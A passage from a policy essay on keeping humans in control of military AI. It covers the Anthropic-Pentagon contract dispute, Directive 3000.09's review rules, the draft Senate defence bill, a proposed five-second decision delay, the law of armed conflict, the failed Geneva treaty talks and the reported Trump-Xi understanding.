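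Klare reports that the Pentagon meanwhile recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement allowed lawful uses but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and that it would keep control of its safety software. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it had rejected from Anthropic. But OpenAI's limits relied heavily on existing law and policy, and the government can change its own policies.

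### Who should set the limits?

The government has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress but not the head of an AI company. A firm that makes missiles doesn't choose their targets, and an army can't safely depend on software that its maker might alter during a war. Amodei himself lists AI companies among the groups that might misuse AI to seize power, and he later wrote that it isn't safe to fully entrust AI to either governments or companies.

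This argument justifies buying from another company, but it is a much weaker justification for the supply-chain designation, which punished Anthropic well beyond the loss of one contract. A company that declines to sell a product for certain uses isn't taking command of the army. The officials who rejected Anthropic's terms were also enforcing executive branch policy, and Congress had not voted on either of the disputed uses.

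"Any lawful use" also permits more than it may seem. Amodei thinks the constitution would probably let the government record conversations in public places on a massive scale. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, so the law had little need to forbid making them. American agencies can also buy personal data that people have shared with private companies, and analyse it in bulk. An official could therefore promise to obey the law and still build much of what Anthropic was worried about.

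Anthropic's refusal had some success as a check on the state. It made the dispute public, and a court ruled against part of the government's response. Anthropic could go to court and stay in business, whereas Xu Qinxian went to prison for his refusal. But Anthropic's refusal failed in much the same way as Xu's, because the government could find someone else to do the job.

The outcome casts doubt on one remedy that Forethought proposed in 2025, which was to restrain leaders through contract terms that a government can't rewrite by itself. The Pentagon didn't need to rewrite Anthropic's terms once it had other suppliers and a way to penalise the company. These limits would be harder to avoid if every capable supplier insisted on the same terms, but companies that compete for military work have good reason to accept looser ones. A limit set by Congress would bind every supplier. It would also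 answer the government's objection, because elected representatives would have chosen it.

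## Do laws, military rules and treaties keep people in control?

Congress has not yet set such a limit. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a policy that the Pentagon first issued for its own staff in November 2012 and can rewrite without a vote in Congress. The law of armed conflict also applies to linked networks. In November 2026, governments argued in Geneva about whether to add a treaty.

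### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of the directive, requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It leaves "appropriate" undefined for a good reason, since a crew defending a ship from missiles can't deliberate over each one, while an officer choosing a building to bomb usually can. But the vagueness also helps anyone who wants to argue that a favoured weapon allows enough judgement. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

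The Pentagon normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice. Its heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. The heads of policy and acquisition and the vice chairman must then all agree before troops receive the weapon.

At the first review, reviewers check that the weapon would finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended and, if it could not, would stop or consult an operator. They also consider the danger to people and objects that are not targets. By the second review, they need evidence that trained operators can switch the weapon's functions on and off, and that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways. Government lawyers examine the weapon at both reviews.

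The testing rules cover more weapons than the senior reviews do. Testers must try out both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, look for unplanned behaviour, and retest after software changes. The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which leaves the Pentagon to decide how many are acceptable.

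Many systems that matter to a linked network never go to senior review. The table applies the directive's definitions to some of them.

| System | Probable category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area and picks a vehicle to attack | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Drone that steers itself into a vehicle its pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Missiles sent at a particular tank formation that an officer has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
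| Ship's defences that shoot down missiles while the crew supervises | Autonomous but exempt | No |
| Supervised drone that shoots at other drones to protect itself | Autonomous but exempt | No |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | Semi-autonomous, or not a weapon at all | No |
| Program that carries out cyberattacks by itself | Outside the directive | No |

The exemption for drones that defend themselves could cover the imagined patrols in the disputed strait, which fired only in self-defence but still started a battle. To qualify, a weapon must let its operator step in before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". The drones would fail that test if the exchange were too fast for people to step in. But the military service buying the drones might itself judge whether they pass, and it would probably consider the case of one drone defending itself against one attacker.

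The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. That waiver doesn't cover the testing rules, but the board that Hegseth set up in January can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

*National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for tighter definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules.

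Annual reviews make sense for a technology that changes this fast, but the memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after Trump signed it, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rushed update could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by recommendations from decision-support systems, which the old directive barely covers.

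### Why reviewing one weapon at a time misses the network

Software like Maven can influence every attack in a campaign without counting as an autonomous weapon. The directive does not apply to systems that aren't weapons. If officials did treat the software as part of a weapon, it would probably count as semi-autonomous, because the directive lets semi-autonomous weapons find possible targets, point them out and rank the ones an operator has selected. An operator must keep control over the decision to select each target or group of targets.

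An officer could technically meet that condition by approving the software's suggestion without judging it, because accepting the suggestion counts as selecting the target, and the directive sets no minimum for how much the officer must know or how long the decision must take. The rule on groups makes this easier by letting an operator select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a single target. The officer in Hill and Gerras's example who approved an attack on forty vehicles at once might therefore be within the rules, even if software had decided which vehicles belonged to the column.

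CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Reviewers would then focus on the software, where most of the decisions now happen. They could check, for example, whether a correction made in one tool reaches the target list in another.

The proposal would be hard to carry out. Central Command and its partners made dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike alone, and Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of release. Three senior officials can't hold two reviews for each change. It is also unclear where a kill chain ends, since weather forecasts and fuel records affect attacks. A narrower rule might work better. It would require a full review of any software that nominates or ranks targets, and a new review only when the software's error rate or list of permitted uses changes.

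### What Congress has done

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would turn much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's Republican majority accepted text that closely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI.

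The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but explains it in more detail. People would have to be able to supervise a system, step in or end an attack, and fall back on manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. After Minab, such records might have shown investigators what the approving officer saw and how old the information was.

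The bill would also create a collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses could be especially useful because they are more common than disasters and can reveal a fault before anyone dies. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to make sure the systems work against a real enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

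The draft forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

A committee has approved these provisions, but the Senate and the House still have to agree on one bill for the president to sign, and it is unclear whether the provisions will survive. The draft also recommended a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. On 30 November, the planners of Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command were still allowing for the possibility that Congress would not act, which suggests that the defence bill was unfinished.

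On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported. The committee's draft partly addresses this concern. It would guarantee an officer a way to intervene and some data to inform the decision, but it would not guarantee enough colleagues or time to use them.

### Would five seconds be enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposes a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the delay when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The rule would not apply to defences that have to react immediately.

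The number comes from research on how quickly people make sense of a situation. People need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of what is going on. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. One of the two studies the group cites for this timing is a laboratory experiment on drivers of automated cars. A driver who looks up from a phone can see the road, but an officer looking at a labelled rectangle on a map may not be able to tell what is inside the building, even with much more than seven seconds.

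The group's own reasoning undermines its five-second figure. It argues that when an operator has ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot accidents, manual and automatic modes hardly differ, because nobody can take in a recommendation and overrule it that fast. The group does call time a "necessary but insufficient condition" and also asks for training, clearer screens and commanders who encourage doubt.

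The second fatal Patriot accident shows how an added human step can fail. After a battery shot down the British Tornado, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that someone had to act deliberately before the system could fire. Later an officer ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system engaged automatically. The officer either didn't know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure.

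A five-second delay would help a little simply by slowing the exchange. In the earlier model, where two forces each respond with 1.2 times the other's last attack, adding five seconds to each ten-second response means attacks grow about 1,500-fold over ten minutes instead of about 56,000-fold. But if the side that fires first has 1,000 missiles, it still runs out after eight minutes, before the people in the model can intervene. Automatic defences, which react fastest, would be exempt from the delay anyway.

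The proposal would do even less to prevent empty approval. It applies to autonomous weapons, not to officers approving a list from Maven. Even if it covered them, the Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name would have met its five-second minimum. A legal minimum can also turn into a target, because a commander who allows six seconds can claim to be exceeding the standard.

A better argument for the proposed law is that it would shift the burden of justification to anyone who wanted to remove the human decision from the process, since they would have to ask for a waiver. At present, people who want to keep a human decision often have to defend the delay.

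The group's other recommendation has had less attention but might achieve more. It would require a supplier, before winning a contract, to describe its system's training data, the ways the system is known to fail, and the uses it has not been certified for. An officer could then learn before a war that a program trained on one country's terrain is unreliable in another's.

### What the law of armed conflict asks of an attacker

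Unlike the directive, the law of armed conflict applies whether or not software counts as a weapon. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds all states.

The duties fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and hold back if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target isn't military, they must cancel or suspend the attack. If they are in doubt about a building that civilians normally use, such as a school, the treaty requires them to presume it is civilian.

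An officer can rely on other people's work to meet these duties, and the treaty does not forbid relying on software. But people still have the duty to verify each target at the time of the decision. Even if a program is right 99 per cent of the time, that record is not enough when something about the present case looks wrong.

An attacker's legal duties depend largely on the word "feasible", which governments generally take to mean practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A program that can compare a target's label with a public map in seconds makes it feasible to do a check that once took an analyst an hour, so AI may increase what the law requires. A commander facing 1,000 targets in a day might argue that nobody could look up every address, but the stricter reading seems better to me for attacks that planners prepare days in advance.

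The law is weaker at holding people responsible afterwards. Attackers are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and a war crime generally requires more than an honest mistake. If an analyst, a programmer and an officer each relied on the one before, a wrong label could lead to many deaths even though none of the three had committed a crime. The treaty also requires its members to review the legality of new weapons, but lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon.

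The International Committee of the Red Cross promotes this body of law but doesn't think it is enough. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the third day of the Geneva conference, it called on states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The conference reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose 128 members decide by consensus. Mexico, Panama, Brazil, New Zealand, Austria, Belgium and Ireland campaigned hardest for binding rules on autonomous weapons and hoped to negotiate a treaty within a year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes in its count some states that were only open to negotiating.

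UN talks in Geneva on an autonomous weapons treaty collapsed early on Saturday 21 November after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The legal news site Jurist reports that American opposition also helped to prevent a mandate for treaty negotiations.

The conference instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate by consensus" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. The experts will draft its contents and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a framework without legal force. By the end of 2028, they may have agreed on a text that isn't legally binding, or they may have no agreed text at all, because any one state can block consensus again.

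The Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate. The Swiss have a point, since the experts now have instructions to draft something and a deadline. But the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to the Guardian.

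Supporters of a treaty could write one among themselves outside the convention, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the mine ban because they fear Russia, so even states that accept a ban may give it up when they feel threatened.

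### Why some states oppose a treaty

Russia argues that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It also raised procedural objections in Geneva. The United States prefers voluntary norms to binding prohibitions, partly because of competition. The Congressional Research Service (2026) records the view that the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

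The argument from existing law is partly right, because the duty to verify a target applies whatever fires the missile, and a state that ignores that duty might ignore a new treaty too. But the duty belongs to a person, and the law does not specify how a weapon must work for that person to fulfil it. If a drone chooses among vehicles an hour after launch, nobody may be able to notice that the target has changed or to cancel the attack. A treaty could require limits on the time and area of an attack, much as the US directive does for US forces.

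The argument from competition is harder to answer, because nobody has a good way to verify compliance. Satellites can count missile silos, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update could quickly turn one into the other. A government that kept its promise would have to trust its rivals to keep theirs.

Neither side's position in Geneva would do much to stop people from approving strikes without real scrutiny. The UN's definition, as Jurist gives it, covers systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A treaty based on that definition would not cover a network in which a tired officer approves each strike, so it might not have restricted Maven even if the seven governments had got everything they wanted.

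### What Trump and Xi agreed

The day before the Geneva talks broke down, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. He described the agreement as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

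Bessent's description of the agreement between Trump and Xi leaves its scope unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as telling CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". If the limit applies only to major actions, a drone that attacks one lorry on its own might be acceptable. Neither statement makes clear whether an officer who accepts a recommendation after three seconds counts as involved.

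According to Faisal, Bessent gave this account in an interview after returning from the talks, and an interview binds neither government. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but Biden and Xi made it themselves.

Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). It could still help officers in either army who want to keep a person in the process, because they can now point to what the leaders reportedly agreed. It also gives diplomats a sentence to build on. But if an American commander saw Chinese drones behaving strangely, the understanding would provide no way to find out whether a person was directing them.

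### Are the rules a working check?

Some of the best evidence that the rules matter comes from people who want to move faster. Trump's memorandum treats some requirements as barriers to deployment, which suggests that they do delay or change it. Two rounds of senior approval also make named officials answerable for an autonomous weapon before it reaches the troops. An officer or engineer who objects to a weapon can cite the directive instead of relying on personal doubts.

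The rules are also more specific than critics sometimes suggest. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is vague, but the rules also require a weapon to stay within a set time and area, and to stop or request human input if it can't. These requirements resemble the preset limits that would do most to contain a fast exchange of fire.

For now, the Pentagon writes the directive, applies it and decides when to waive it. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that when DefenseScoop asked about the reviews, a spokesperson refused to discuss the process for any particular weapon. The public therefore doesn't know how many weapons have gone through senior review or whether officials have ever rejected one, and can't tell whether they apply the directive strictly or approve every weapon they see.

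Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a detailed review would show an enemy how to defeat the weapon. But the Pentagon could publish yearly totals of reviews, rejections and waivers without naming any system, and Congress could require it to. A sudden rise in waivers during a war would then be visible in time to question it.
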